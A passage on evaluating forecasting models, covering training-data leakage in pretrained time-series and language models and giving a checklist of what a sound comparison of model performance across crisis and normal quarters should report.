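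The same caution applies to pretrained time-series models such as Chronos and Moirai. Users who do not know which series and years were in the training data may be testing recall without realising it. One remedy is to train on artificial data, as in TabPFN. Another is to train a series of language models, each on text up to a certain date. Researchers have tried this for share returns, but Alam and colleagues leave open how well it works for macroeconomic data, which are much sparser.

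### What a sound comparison reports

- The errors for the full test, for each crisis and for the remaining quarters, with the number of quarters and separate crises in each, and who chose the dates.
- A chart of the loss differential over time, and a test of its average that allows for serial correlation.
- Whether an indicator available at the time, in the version published then, predicted which model would do better.
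- How often each model forecast a slump that did not come.
- Whether the ranking survives the removal of any one crisis quarter.
- Every model and setting that the researchers tried, and which choices they made before seeing the test results.
- Which version of the data the models used, and which version served as the outcome.
- For pretrained models, the last date in the training data and separate results for later dates.
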